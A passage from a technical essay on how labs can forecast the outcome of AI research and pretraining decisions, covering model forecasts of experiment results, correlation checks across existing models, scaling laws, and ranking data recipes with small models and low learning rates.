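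Every model underestimated the large changes. When the score changed by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted a change of about 1.2 on average and Kimi K3 about 0.5. Scaling the forecasts up would be a mistake, because an uncertain forecaster should hedge and will then fall short on the ideas that turn out to be extreme. A lab has the forecast and wants to know the result, so it needs a line fitted to predict the actual change from the forecast. The slope of that line is $R^2$ divided by the slope that Bansal and colleagues report for the opposite direction, which for Opus 5.5 gives $0.49/0.61 = 0.80$. An idea that Opus 5.5 predicts will gain one standard deviation therefore gains about 0.8 on average. The last column of the table shows that all five models' forecasts are too extreme by this measure.

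Accuracy also varied a lot by task. Opus 5.5's predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for classifying dog breeds, and a lab can't know which of these a new problem resembles.

The forecasters in these contests predicted the results of small runs. Each run had to finish within 15 minutes, and none pretrained a language model. A lab would use a run like this only to decide whether to do a larger one. Nobody tested whether the forecasters could foresee two methods switching rank at a thousand times the compute.

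Since each idea ran only once, some of the forecasting error must be noise in the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the noise in a similar test. Forecasters predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments after seeing the earlier experiments and scores from the same project. The error is in units of the project's typical change from one score to the next. Predicting that each score will match the previous one gives an error of 0.61. Rerunning 24 of the experiments nine times each showed that even a perfect forecaster couldn't get below about 0.21. The best models are about halfway between these two errors, and the error has been falling by about 0.05 a year.

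### Forecasting training runs

People did somewhat better in a test with clearer answers. In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed forecasters a synthetic dataset and three training recipes and asked which recipe would do best. They kept only questions whose winner held up across ten random seeds. Guessing would give 33%. Ten machine-learning researchers averaged 51%, and the best of them scored 66%. The leading language models scored about 76%.

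Ren and colleagues fitted a formula to four models that lets us compare this with the results on pairs. With $k$ choices, accuracy is about $a + (1-a)/k$, as if the forecaster knew a share $a$ of the answers and guessed the rest. By this formula, the models' 76% corresponds to 82% on pairs. If the formula also holds for people, the researchers' 51% corresponds to about 63%.

The models were much better at comparing optimizers than architectures. When only the optimizer differed, the leading models answered 85% to 87% of questions correctly. When only the architecture differed, they scored 58% to 61% and GPT-6 Astra scored 38%, while the best researcher scored 65%. Changing the dataset also had little effect on the models' answers. Ren and colleagues made pairs of questions with the same three recipes but different datasets. The models changed their answer on only 6% to 23% of all the pairs,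 and where the change of dataset changed the winner, their accuracy fell to between 46% and 50%. These were toy datasets, but the results are a bad sign for using language models to decide which training data to buy.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to a lab's own decisions. The group, mostly at Amazon, collected 2,653 experiments that had used about 172,000 GPU hours. The experiments covered nine set-ups, five of which pretrained ordinary language models of 100 to 190 million parameters. Claude Opus 5 predicted the gain from each proposed change to a set-up's standard recipe. Across the five pretraining set-ups, the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains ranged from 0.42 to 0.74 and averaged 0.63. Rank correlation compares the order of the ideas, not the size of their gains. Under the normal model, the average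 corresponds to a decision accuracy of about 72%.

Given two of a lab's small pretraining experiments, a current model that has never seen the lab's results can probably pick the better one about 70% of the time. No comparable figure exists for large runs.

### Predicting what experts prefer

No experiment settles whether a research problem is worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore treats the opinions of experienced AI safety researchers as the correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and four researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion. After discussion, it was 68% for scores the researchers were strongly confident in. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals whose confident scores differ by at least two points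 on a five-point scale, and estimated agreement on these pairs is 77%.

Claude Fable 5 matched the answer key on 60% of pairs. In the accompanying paper, Baig and colleagues report that frontier models scored from about 41% to 60%, with a margin of error of roughly ten points on each score. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the top models on general tests of AI agents.

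A model with a low score here disagrees with these researchers, but it could still be right about which project would succeed. The 53% figure may matter more to a lab, because it means that two experienced people who read the same proposals separately agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The researchers that Wen and colleagues hired also agreed only a little more than chance would predict. They sided with their own panel's majority 75% of the time, and five people choosing at random would do so 69% of the time. If one senior person decides what gets run, much of the decision probably depends on who that person is.

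*TastyBench* instead tests how well models predict the rate at which a paper collects citations. Frontier models did badly. The paper suggests that citations are probably a poor proxy for good research judgment, so the result is weak evidence about gates.

### Getting a usable forecast

A lab should ask for a number, such as a predicted gain of 0.01 in loss, rather than a word like "promising", because it can average, score and scale down numbers. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) includes a good prompt template. It gives the reference recipe with its measured result, the exact settings that would change and a catalogue of past experiments. The model has to return a median predicted gain, its main uncertainty and a finding that would prove its reasoning wrong.

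If a lab cares whether a result will pass a threshold, it can ask for the probability that it will. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models read recent papers, propose 415 small experiments and state how likely each was to pass a threshold set in advance. A separate system then attempted all of them, including those the models ranked last. Kanke used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the experiment passed, 0 if not), so lower is better. The proposing models scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a baseline that gave every experiment the pass rate seen on the other papers.

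When all six models forecast every experiment, their individual scores ranged from 0.179 (the best) to 0.216, and the average of their probabilities also scored 0.179. Averaging matched the best forecaster without anyone having to know in advance which model that was. The models that made the proposals had read more than the outside forecasters, but a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the proposals, forecast about as well, so a lab loses little accuracy by asking someone other than the idea's author.

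The forecasters do have to be independent. If each of $k$ forecasters has a correlation $r$ with the results, and any two of them correlate with each other at $q$, their average has a correlation of

$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)q}}.$$

Suppose five forecasters each have $r = 0.5$, which means each gets about 67% of pairs right. If their errors are independent, $q$ is $r^2 = 0.25$, and their average forecast reaches a correlation of 0.79 and gets 79% of pairs right. If they mostly think alike, with $q = 0.8$, the average reaches only 0.55 and 68%, so the four extra forecasters add almost nothing. Kanke found that models from one provider rank experiments more like each other than like models from other providers, so it makes sense to mix providers. People should also write down their predictions before discussing them.

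Records of past runs improve predictions more than anything else anyone has measured. Wang and colleagues tested five set-ups, adding earlier results from the same set-up to the prompt. The average rank correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.77, which means the share of pairs ordered correctly rose from about 68% to 79%. When the model picked three candidates out of sixteen, the records cut the regret by 58%. In a comparison of 13 language models on one set-up, the weakest model with records beat the strongest without them. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89.

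Records of past results have to be relevant to improve predictions. Ren and colleagues put ten solved questions into the prompt and saw no reliable gain, perhaps because each question had its own dataset and recipes. In the Amazon study, results from other pretraining set-ups raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, but such results can also mislead. A simple statistical method that copied the results of similar past changes predicted a gain of 0.018 for a variant of an optimizer called Muon. The target recipe already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, given the recipe but no records, had predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035.

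A lab can start with a small archive of past results. Using 34 past results raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62 for reinforcement learning on code with a 7-billion-parameter model, where each experiment took about 400 GPU hours.

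## Checking for a correlation in models that already exist

A lab with no archive of its own can still learn from models that others have trained. Most proposals for an expensive run depend on a claim of the form "increasing X will improve Y". If the claim is true, existing models with more X will usually have better Y, and the lab can check for that pattern before it trains anything.

Suppose a lab wants to add program code to its pretraining data because it expects the code to improve mathematical reasoning. The pilot correlation then goes as follows:

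1. Write down the link and its direction. Here, a larger share of code (X) should go with a higher score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems (Y).
2. List the models, datasets or checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) that allow a measurement of both, and measure Y in the same way for all of them.
3. Decide what to adjust for, above all training compute.
4. Set the correlation below which the lab will drop the run, for example 0.3.
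5. Calculate the correlation with its margin of error, and apply the rule.

Measuring X is often the hardest part. König and colleagues point out that many developers of open models don't publish their data mix, so researchers often substitute something they can measure, such as a model's loss on code.

### How little ten models can show

If ten models give a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89. The usual calculation converts $r$ to $z = \operatorname{artanh}(r)$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ models, and converts the ends of the interval for $z$ back to correlations. This range corresponds to a decision accuracy of 48% to 85%.

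If a lab tested ten models and kept only links with a measured correlation of at least 0.3, it would drop about 15% of links whose true correlation is 0.6 and keep about 20% of those whose true correlation is zero. With 32 models, these error rates fall to about 2% and 5%.

That assumes independent models, and models from one family (a series by one developer, with a similar recipe) are far from independent. If a family of $m$ models has within-family correlations of $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ on the two measures, $n$ models are worth only about

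$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho_X\rho_Y}$$

independent ones. Fifty models in ten families of five, with both correlations at 0.9, count as about 12. A lab can keep one model per family, or at least calculate its margin of error with each family as a single group.

The range of X matters too, for the same reason that forecasts do worse when the results of a lab's ideas vary less. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 across a varied set of models, but the lab's own candidates vary only a fraction $u$ as much in X. If the slope and the noise stay the same, the correlation among the candidates is

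$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

At $u = 1/4$ it drops to 0.32, and decision accuracy drops from 80% to 60%. A relation that separates good models from terrible ones may not help much in choosing between two good ones.

Scale causes a different problem, because almost everything improves with it. If X and Y each have a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of compute $C$, they will have a correlation of 0.64 with each other even if nothing else connects them. The correlation at fixed compute is

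$$r_{XY\cdot C} = \frac{r_{XY}-r_{XC}\,r_{YC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XC}^2)(1-r_{YC}^2)}},$$

so an impressive-looking 0.70 between X and Y shrinks to 0.17. The lab should always ask whether X predicts Y better than model size or compute does.

### Observational scaling laws

In the best-known study of this kind, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used nearly 100 public models to predict how larger models would perform. They began with 77 base models (models that have only been pretrained) from 21 families. The models' scores on eight standard benchmarks were so closely related that three weighted sums of the scores captured about 97% of the variation. One of these sums, roughly an average of all eight scores, captured nearly 80% by itself.

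Within each family, this general score rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but some families gained more from the same compute than others. Ruan and colleagues therefore put capabilities between compute and the task they wanted to predict:

$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f, \qquad \sigma^{-1}(Y) \approx \beta^{\top} S + \alpha.$$

$S$ holds a model's three capability scores, and $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how family $f$ turns compute into capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the predicted accuracy $Y$ between 0 and 1. All families share $\beta$ and $\alpha$, so every model helps fit the curve.

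They fitted the curves to weaker models, usually the 47 with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, and used them to predict how well the stronger models would perform. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on four tasks where earlier researchers had thought performance couldn't be predicted from small models.

| Task | Error when predicting from compute | Error when predicting from capabilities |
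|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves predicted the newer models' performance well.

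This method can screen techniques that a lab applies to a finished model. For chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason step by step, Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve with the technique and one without it, and the distance between the curves predicted the gain in stronger models. Twelve well-chosen models gave much the same curves as all 47. The method is much less useful for choosing a pretraining recipe, because it requires the new model's benchmark scores, which the lab can't get without training the model.

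More recently, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated what a given amount of pretraining compute can achieve. They used about 7,000 checkpoints from 2022 to 2026, most of them post-trained, to estimate the score that 98% of models don't exceed at each level of compute. At $10^{24}$ FLOPs, this score is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark.

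Zhang and colleagues then fitted the limit to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the limit was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. They add that a new kind of recipe could exceed the limit on any benchmark, so the limit is a poor reason to reject an idea that no existing model uses.

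### Choosing data without training a model

In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) tested whether correlations can be used to choose pretraining data, using 90 public models and text from 9,841 websites. For each site, they checked, for every pair of models, whether the one with the better benchmark score also predicted the site's text better. They ranked the sites by the strength of this relation and took text from the top of the list until they had enough. They then trained a simple classifier on the selected text to pick individual pages.

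A person would not choose these sites. The ten most correlated with scores on ARC Easy, a school science test, included the sites of an optometrist, two children's hospitals and an animal hospital.

Thrush and colleagues then trained models with 160 million parameters on the selected text. Across eight benchmarks, their method ranked 1.75 on average among the methods compared, against 3.75 for random selection. The best hand-made filter averaged 1.375, but only after someone matched its language setting to each benchmark.

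In pre-registered tests on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the method gave consistent gains on raw web text, and the gains grew with scale. It gave no gains on text that others had already filtered heavily. Correlations in the filtered text ranged only from 0.23 to 0.33, compared with −0.07 to 0.32 in the raw text, so the method had little basis for choosing some sites over others. A lab can check this range before it trains any models.

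The 90 models were also not independent of one another. Many were checkpoints from a single training run, and models from the same family had similar patterns of loss. The tests on newly trained models are much better evidence for the method than the correlations are.

In a later study, *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) analysed 92 open models. They predicted benchmark scores 3% to 28% better, in relative terms, when they added design choices, including the make-up of the training data, to model size and token count. Their results suggest that training data with 15% to 25% code gives a good balance between language and programming tasks.

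Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, used 52 public models to estimate how each type of data affects each benchmark. On held-out models, their formula predicted results on the programming benchmark HumanEval with an $R^2$ of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for size and token count alone. They then used the formula to design the best and worst data mixes for three benchmarks and trained small models on both. The table gives each model's loss on the correct answers, in bits per byte (lower is better).

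| Benchmark | Parameters | Equal mix | Predicted best | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 30 million | 1.268 | 1.110 | 1.503 |
| HumanEval | 150 million | 0.868 | 0.721 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K | 30 million | 1.818 | 1.779 | 1.935 |
| GSM8K | 150 million | 1.643 | 1.402 | 1.591 |
| IFEval | 30 million | 1.451 | 1.513 | 1.551 |
| IFEval | 150 million | 1.366 | 1.324 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mix beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons, but this is an easy test because a lab rarely has to choose between the best mix and the worst. The predicted best mix lost to the equal mix once. The predicted worst mix also beat the equal mix on GSM8K at the larger size.

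It probably helped that 30 of the 52 models came from *DataDecide* (2025), which includes models trained with certain kinds of data removed. *DataDecide* notes that the effect of data is hard to isolate in ordinary public models because they also differ in optimizer and design. So this result only partly supports looking for correlations in models that happen to exist.

### Scoring networks before they are trained

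Researchers in neural architecture search, which automates the design of networks, have tried a check that takes even less compute. A *training-free score* is a number calculated from an untrained network, often in under five seconds according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023). To calculate one such score, the gradient norm, they pass a small batch of data through the network and add up how strongly the loss responds to the parameters in each layer. They validate these scores on large public tables of already trained networks.

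*Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (Li, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) compared many of these methods with simply counting parameters. The table shows the accuracy of the network that each method ranked first in one public set of networks, on two image-recognition tasks.

| Method of choosing | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|
| Best network in the set | 73.5% | 47.3% |
| Parameter count | 71.1% | 41.4% |
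| Zen-score | 68.1% | 40.8% |
| Jacobian covariance | 68.9% | 25.1% |
| Gradient norm | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| GraSP | 60.0% | 5.5% |

No score consistently beat parameter count across the main sets of networks. Gradient norm and GraSP were among the scores that correlated well with accuracy across the whole set, but the networks they ranked first were bad. Among the top 5% of networks, nearly all the correlations fell sharply, including that of parameter count. This is the restricted-range problem, and it occurs among the networks a lab would be choosing from.

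The scores did better in some other settings. Among networks that need equal resources to run, a search using the best of them found one with 73.6% accuracy on ImageNet in 37 GPU hours. A search that counted operations reached 73.1% in 1.5 GPU hours, and one that involved training reached 74.4% in 200 GPU hours. These results are from image networks in 2023, but researchers are still looking for better scores, as in *ZAPS* (2026).

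### When the pattern disappears

A strong correlation in a large, varied sample can still mislead if X and Y both changed over calendar time. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

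Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each benchmark, and both gaps shrank to half a point. The newer models had apparently seen more material of this kind in pretraining. To check, the researchers trained copies of the older models on practice material and compared them with the originals, finding gaps of about 9 and 22 points. Training both groups on more practice material removed those gaps too.

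A lab that looked only at the original scores could have credited almost any design that became popular after November 2023 with a large gain in mathematics. Adjusting for compute wouldn't have helped, because the gaps existed even at equal compute. The lab could compare models from the same few months, or give all of them the same practice before testing. König and colleagues warn that after equal practice, the scores measure how well a model adapts to the test rather than what it learned in pretraining.

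A correlation can also stop holding once developers train for the measure. MMLU lists its answers by letter. The standard method for two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer, and the newer models had no significant lead on them. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote those questions with lettered answers, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Much of their advantage on MMLU therefore seems to come from skill with lettered questions. If a lab had found that MMLU scores were a good sign of general ability in older models, and then trained on lettered questions to raise them, the scores would have risen without much gain in general ability. At least one measure of Y should use a format that the proposed change doesn't train the model on.

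### Fine-tuning in place of pretraining

If correlations are this unreliable, a lab might prefer to test the change directly by fine-tuning an existing model on the new data, for a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining. The model can be full-size, which removes the concern about scale. But fine-tuning on the new data is a different change from pretraining on it, and is known as a *proxy treatment*.

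König and colleagues give an example from privacy research. A developer may want to know whether an attacker could recover private records from a model pretrained on them. Pretraining with and without the records is too expensive, so researchers often fine-tune a model on them for several passes and then attack it. Repeated passes make the records easier to recover, whereas in pretraining a model typically sees a record once and usually forgets it if it came early. The fine-tuning test therefore tends to overstate the leakage, and a developer who relies on it may weaken the model by adding unnecessary privacy protection.

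The same thing can happen with abilities. Many older models that had been guessing on MMLU gained ten points or more after training on about 30 million tokens of practice material. If a lab fine-tunes on mathematical text and GSM8K scores jump, the model may mostly have learned how to answer such questions, which post-training would have taught it anyway.

A closer stand-in is to take a checkpoint from partway through pretraining and continue training with the new data mixed in at the planned proportion, without repeating it. This still can't show what the data would do if it were included from the start. A lab that plans to use the shortcut often should run both versions on a small model at least once and check whether the results agree.

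### When there is no correlation

Suppose the pilot finds a correlation of 0.05. With ten models, the 95% interval runs from −0.60 to 0.66, so the lab has learned almost nothing. With 50 independent models, the interval runs from −0.23 to 0.32, which rules out a strong straight-line relation among models like these. The lab can then reasonably drop the run if the reason for it was that X explains why some current models are better than others.

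X could still work, because a common cause can hide a relation as easily as create one. For example, if X is more common in small models, with a correlation of −0.5 with log compute, and Y has a correlation of 0.8 with log compute, then X and Y can have a raw correlation of zero but a correlation of 0.77 at fixed compute.

The relation may also not be a straight line. If the best share of code is around 20%, models with too little code and models with too much can cancel out in the correlation, so the lab should plot the data before it takes a zero correlation to mean that X has no effect. Or X may help only in combination with something else. Hamidieh and colleagues estimated that code and mathematical text together help more than the sum of their separate effects, and a sample in which few models had both would not show most of that extra benefit.

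The check is weakest for new ideas. If no existing model has the feature being tested, the feature doesn't vary and there is no correlation to calculate. If a few models have a little of it, the result is very weak evidence about a run that would use ten times as much. To test such ideas, a lab has to train at least a small model.

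## Ranking training data with small models

Labs often use small models to choose a *data recipe*, which is a particular way of selecting, filtering and mixing training text. The standard procedure is to train one small model on each candidate recipe, keeping model size, number of training tokens and hyperparameters the same so that only the data differs. The lab then ranks the recipes by benchmark score, or by loss on text kept out of training, and trains the full-size model on the top-ranked recipe.

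To find out how often this works, someone has to pay for full-size runs of the losing recipes too.

### What 1,050 models showed

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI did this for *DataDecide*, using about 820,000 GPU hours, three times as many as SmolLM3's main run. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. The recipes include well-known public collections of web text, versions of them without code or without Reddit posts, versions with stricter quality filters, and blends of two collections. Every model got about 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on 100 billion tokens.

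The correct ranking of the 25 data recipes here is the one from models with 1 billion parameters, with scores averaged over three seeds and ten multiple-choice benchmarks. A ranking from models with 150 million parameters agreed with it on about 80% of the 300 pairs of recipes. Each small run took about 2% of the compute of a large one, so testing all 25 recipes at the small size took about half the compute of a single large run.

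Decision accuracy rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of compute. For the same compute, stopping a larger model early gave about as good a prediction as training a smaller one to the end, so a lab doesn't have to finish its test runs.

Some of the 20% of pairs counted as wrong predictions must be errors in the 1-billion-parameter ranking used to score them. For some recipes, repeated runs at that size had a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most benchmarks. Averaging three runs reduces that to about 1.2 points, which can still put two close recipes in the wrong order. The 80% accuracy is an average over easy and hard pairs, so a lab that has already discarded its bad recipes should expect lower accuracy.

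The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several small sizes and extrapolating to the target. None gave better decisions than ranking the recipes at a single size with the same compute. This is a little surprising, because only extrapolation can predict that two recipes will change places at a larger size. The high accuracy of the simple ranking suggests that few recipes really do so between the small sizes and 1 billion parameters. The measured curves often cross, but real crossovers are hard to tell from noise.

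### Scoring answers by their probability

Small models get few hard questions right, so their accuracy hardly distinguishes one recipe from another. The probability a model assigns to the correct answer is more informative. Suppose a better recipe raises that probability from 0.10 to 0.15 while a wrong answer stays at 0.30. The model still picks the wrong answer, so its accuracy doesn't reflect the improvement.

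With this measure, *DataDecide* reached over 80% decision accuracy on several benchmarks using 0.01% of the target's compute, roughly what a 10-million-parameter model used. The benchmarks include MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag (choosing the ending of a passage) and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. Small models' accuracy on the programming tests had predicted almost nothing.

At small sizes, the total probability of all the listed answers, including the wrong ones, worked about as well as the probability of the correct answer alone. So the correct answer's probability probably reflects how much text on the subject a model has seen more than whether it can tell right answers from wrong ones. That would also explain why plain accuracy tends to predict better once the small models use at least about a tenth of the target's compute.

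*Signal and Noise* compares ranking the same 25 recipes by benchmark score with ranking them by loss on the correct answer, measured in bits per byte. The table gives decision accuracy from 150 million to 1 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Ranking by benchmark score | Ranking by bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 74% | 95% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55% | 80% |
| MATH | 51% | 90% |
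| GSM8K | 46% | 77% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73% | 73% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69% | 66% |
| Average of 30 benchmarks | 77% | 84% |

The 90% for MATH is the accuracy of small models at predicting which recipe will give the lower loss on written solutions, because *Signal and Noise* applies the same measure to the small and large models. A lab usually wants to know which recipe will produce a model that solves more problems. *DataDecide* tested that on two mathematics benchmarks, and prediction accuracy stayed close to chance whichever measure it used for the small models. Accuracy passed 80% only when the measure at the target size changed too.

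BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was just as hard to predict. Even the 1-billion-parameter models barely beat guessing on it, so their ranking is mostly noise and no small test could predict it. SocialIQA was hard to predict at every size when scored by accuracy. ARC Easy was far easier, and tests using a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute gave useful predictions.

### How many seeds a gap needs

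Suppose recipe A is truly better than recipe B by $\Delta$ points at the size of the test, and the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the lab trains $n$ models on each recipe and compares the averages, it picks A with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. To be right 95% of the time, the lab needs about $5.4\,(\sigma/\Delta)^2$ runs of each recipe.

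If $\sigma$ is 2 points, the highest figure from DataDecide, and two recipes differ by 1 point, comparing one run of each identifies the better recipe only 64% of the time. Three runs of each raise that to 73%, and reaching 95% takes 22 runs of each. If the gap is 2 points, six runs of each are enough to reach 95%.

A lab that hasn't repeated any runs can roughly estimate $\sigma$ from how much scores vary between checkpoints late in a single run. On ARC Challenge, scores from the last 30 checkpoints of one 1-billion-parameter model spanned 1.7 points. *Signal and Noise* trained ten such models with different starting values and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an $R^2$ of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order.

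The next table shows how many runs of each recipe are needed to detect a gap of 2% of the score with 95% reliability. It uses the published checkpoint noise of the OLMo 2 models at two sizes, as a percentage of the average score, and assumes that noise between runs is as large as noise between checkpoints.

| Benchmark | Noise at 1.5 billion parameters | Runs needed | Noise at 32 billion parameters | Runs needed |
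|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.5% | 1 | 0.3% | 1 |
| MMLU | 1.0% | 2 | 1.2% | 2 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.1% | 6 | 1.4% | 3 |
| HumanEval | 12.4% | about 210 | 3.7% | 19 |
| GSM8K | 15.3% | about 320 | 2.4% | 8 |
| MATH | 25.0% | about 850 | 4.0% | 22 |

Training 850 small models to compare two recipes on MATH is impractical. But the table somewhat overstates how hard it is to compare recipes on the hard benchmarks, because models' scores also differ more on them. Among models trained with about as much compute as the 1.5-billion-parameter one, the gap between the best and worst scores was 59% of the average score on GSM8K, compared with 18% on HellaSwag.

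*Signal and Noise* defines a benchmark's *signal-to-noise ratio* as the gap between the best and worst models' scores divided by the noise, with both expressed as fractions of the average score. Across benchmarks, this ratio correlated with decision accuracy (0.79), but neither signal nor noise did alone. A lab can calculate the ratio from its small models before using a benchmark to choose between recipes.

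The best benchmarks to use depend on model size. As models grew from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the ratio fell from 8.7 to 2.0 for SocialIQA and rose from 2.3 to 10.2 for MATH. Using more questions doesn't necessarily help. A sample of 1,000 questions from ARC Easy led to better decisions than all of MMLU, which is more than ten times as long. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the full test.

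The improvement that takes the least compute is to average the scores of the last few checkpoints, which needs no extra training. This raised decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average from 69% to 71% when models with 60 million parameters were used to predict the ranking at 1 billion.

### When the learning rate picks the winner

Running more seeds can't correct for a training setting that favors one data recipe. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a popular collection of filtered web text, and on a version with a stricter filter against repetitive documents. They used two similar learning rates that a practitioner might reasonably choose. DCLM gave better loss and a better average on five benchmarks at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at the higher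 rate. They ran three seeds of each, so noise is unlikely to explain the reversal.

A single step of training shows how this can happen. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the training data (how steeply the loss rises as each parameter changes), $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient on the validation text, $H$ the curvature of the validation loss and $\eta$ the learning rate. One step of plain gradient descent changes the validation loss by about

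$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g.$$

The first-order term is large when a step that helps on the training data also helps on the validation text. The second-order term is the loss from overshooting. Because it grows with the square of the learning rate, it hardly matters at very low rates but can determine the ranking at ordinary ones.

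Suppose dataset A has an alignment $g_{\text{val}}\cdot g$ of 1.0 and a curvature term $g^{\top}Hg$ of 4, while dataset B has values of 0.9 and 2. A reduces the loss more at learning rates below 0.1, and B reduces it more at higher rates. At 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0098 with A and 0.0089 with B. At 0.2, it falls by 0.12 with A and 0.14 with B.

Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a very low learning rate, about $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ instead of the usual $3\times10^{-4}$, so that the first-order term determines the ranking. These models learn too slowly to be useful as products, but the lab only needs to know how they rank.

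The one-step formula explains why rankings flip, but not why a very low learning rate should find the recipe that is best after tuning. In the example, A wins at any very low rate, but B is better when each dataset gets its own best rate, because the loss then falls by 0.125 with A and about 0.20 with B. Wang and colleagues support the use of very low rates with a large set of experiments and a proof for random-feature models, a simplified kind of network in which only the last layer trains.

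The experiments covered 23 recipes and target models with up to 1 billion parameters. For each recipe, the researchers tuned the target model over a grid of learning rates, batch sizes and weight decays (which keep the parameters small). The project took more than 20,000 training runs. The rank correlation between the small models' results and those of the tuned targets was below 0.75 when the small models used the usual learning rate, and above 0.95 when they used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Under the normal model, this means the share of recipe pairs that the small models ranked correctly rose from less than 78% to more than 90%.

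If a lab trained only the top few recipes at full size, and chose them with small models at the usual learning rate, the regret (the extra validation loss compared with the best recipe) could exceed 0.25. That is more than five times the 0.05 gap between the two methods in the invented loss curves at the start.

Wang and colleagues also calculated gradient alignment directly over the first 2,000 steps. Its rank correlation with the tuned targets stayed at about 0.88, even at learning rates where the correlation for the small models' own loss fell below 0.4. The first-order term therefore seems to provide most of the useful information. With the low learning rate, results also vary less between seeds, and in one test the rank correlation was already above 0.95 after 27% of the training steps.

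I would still be careful with the choice of validation text.

Alignment is high when the training data resembles the validation text, so the method favors such data. Most of these results use validation text from the Pile, an older public collection, and 10 of the 23 recipes are also mixtures from the Pile. In another six recipes, 50% to 100% of the text came from pages that a filter had rated as good, and the rest came from pages it had rated as poor. After tuning, the half-and-half mixture had the lowest loss on the Pile. A lab with different validation text might well have preferred a cleaner mixture.

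### Two definitions of the best data

The 80% from *DataDecide* and the result below 0.75 from Wang and colleagues don't contradict each other, because the two studies define the best recipe differently. In DataDecide, a formula sets the hyperparameters for each model size, and all 25 recipes share them. The best recipe is the one that wins with those settings. Wang and colleagues instead look for

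$$i^* = \arg\min_i\, \min_{\lambda}\, \ell_{\text{val}}(D_i, \lambda),$$

the recipe $D_i$ with the lowest validation loss after the lab has found the best hyperparameters $\lambda$ for it.

If a recipe suits the shared settings, it can win at both sizes, and DataDecide then counts the small test as correct, even though tuning might have reversed the result at full size. The 80% therefore applies best to a lab that will reuse the settings from its last model. Wang and colleagues describe it as common practice for one team to pick the data and another to then tune the training for it. Their definition fits a lab that works this way better. Such a lab could also tune every small model separately, but that multiplies the number of runs.

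The method assumes that the model sees each document once. The paper leaves repeated data and mixtures that change during training to future work.

### Agreement across sizes

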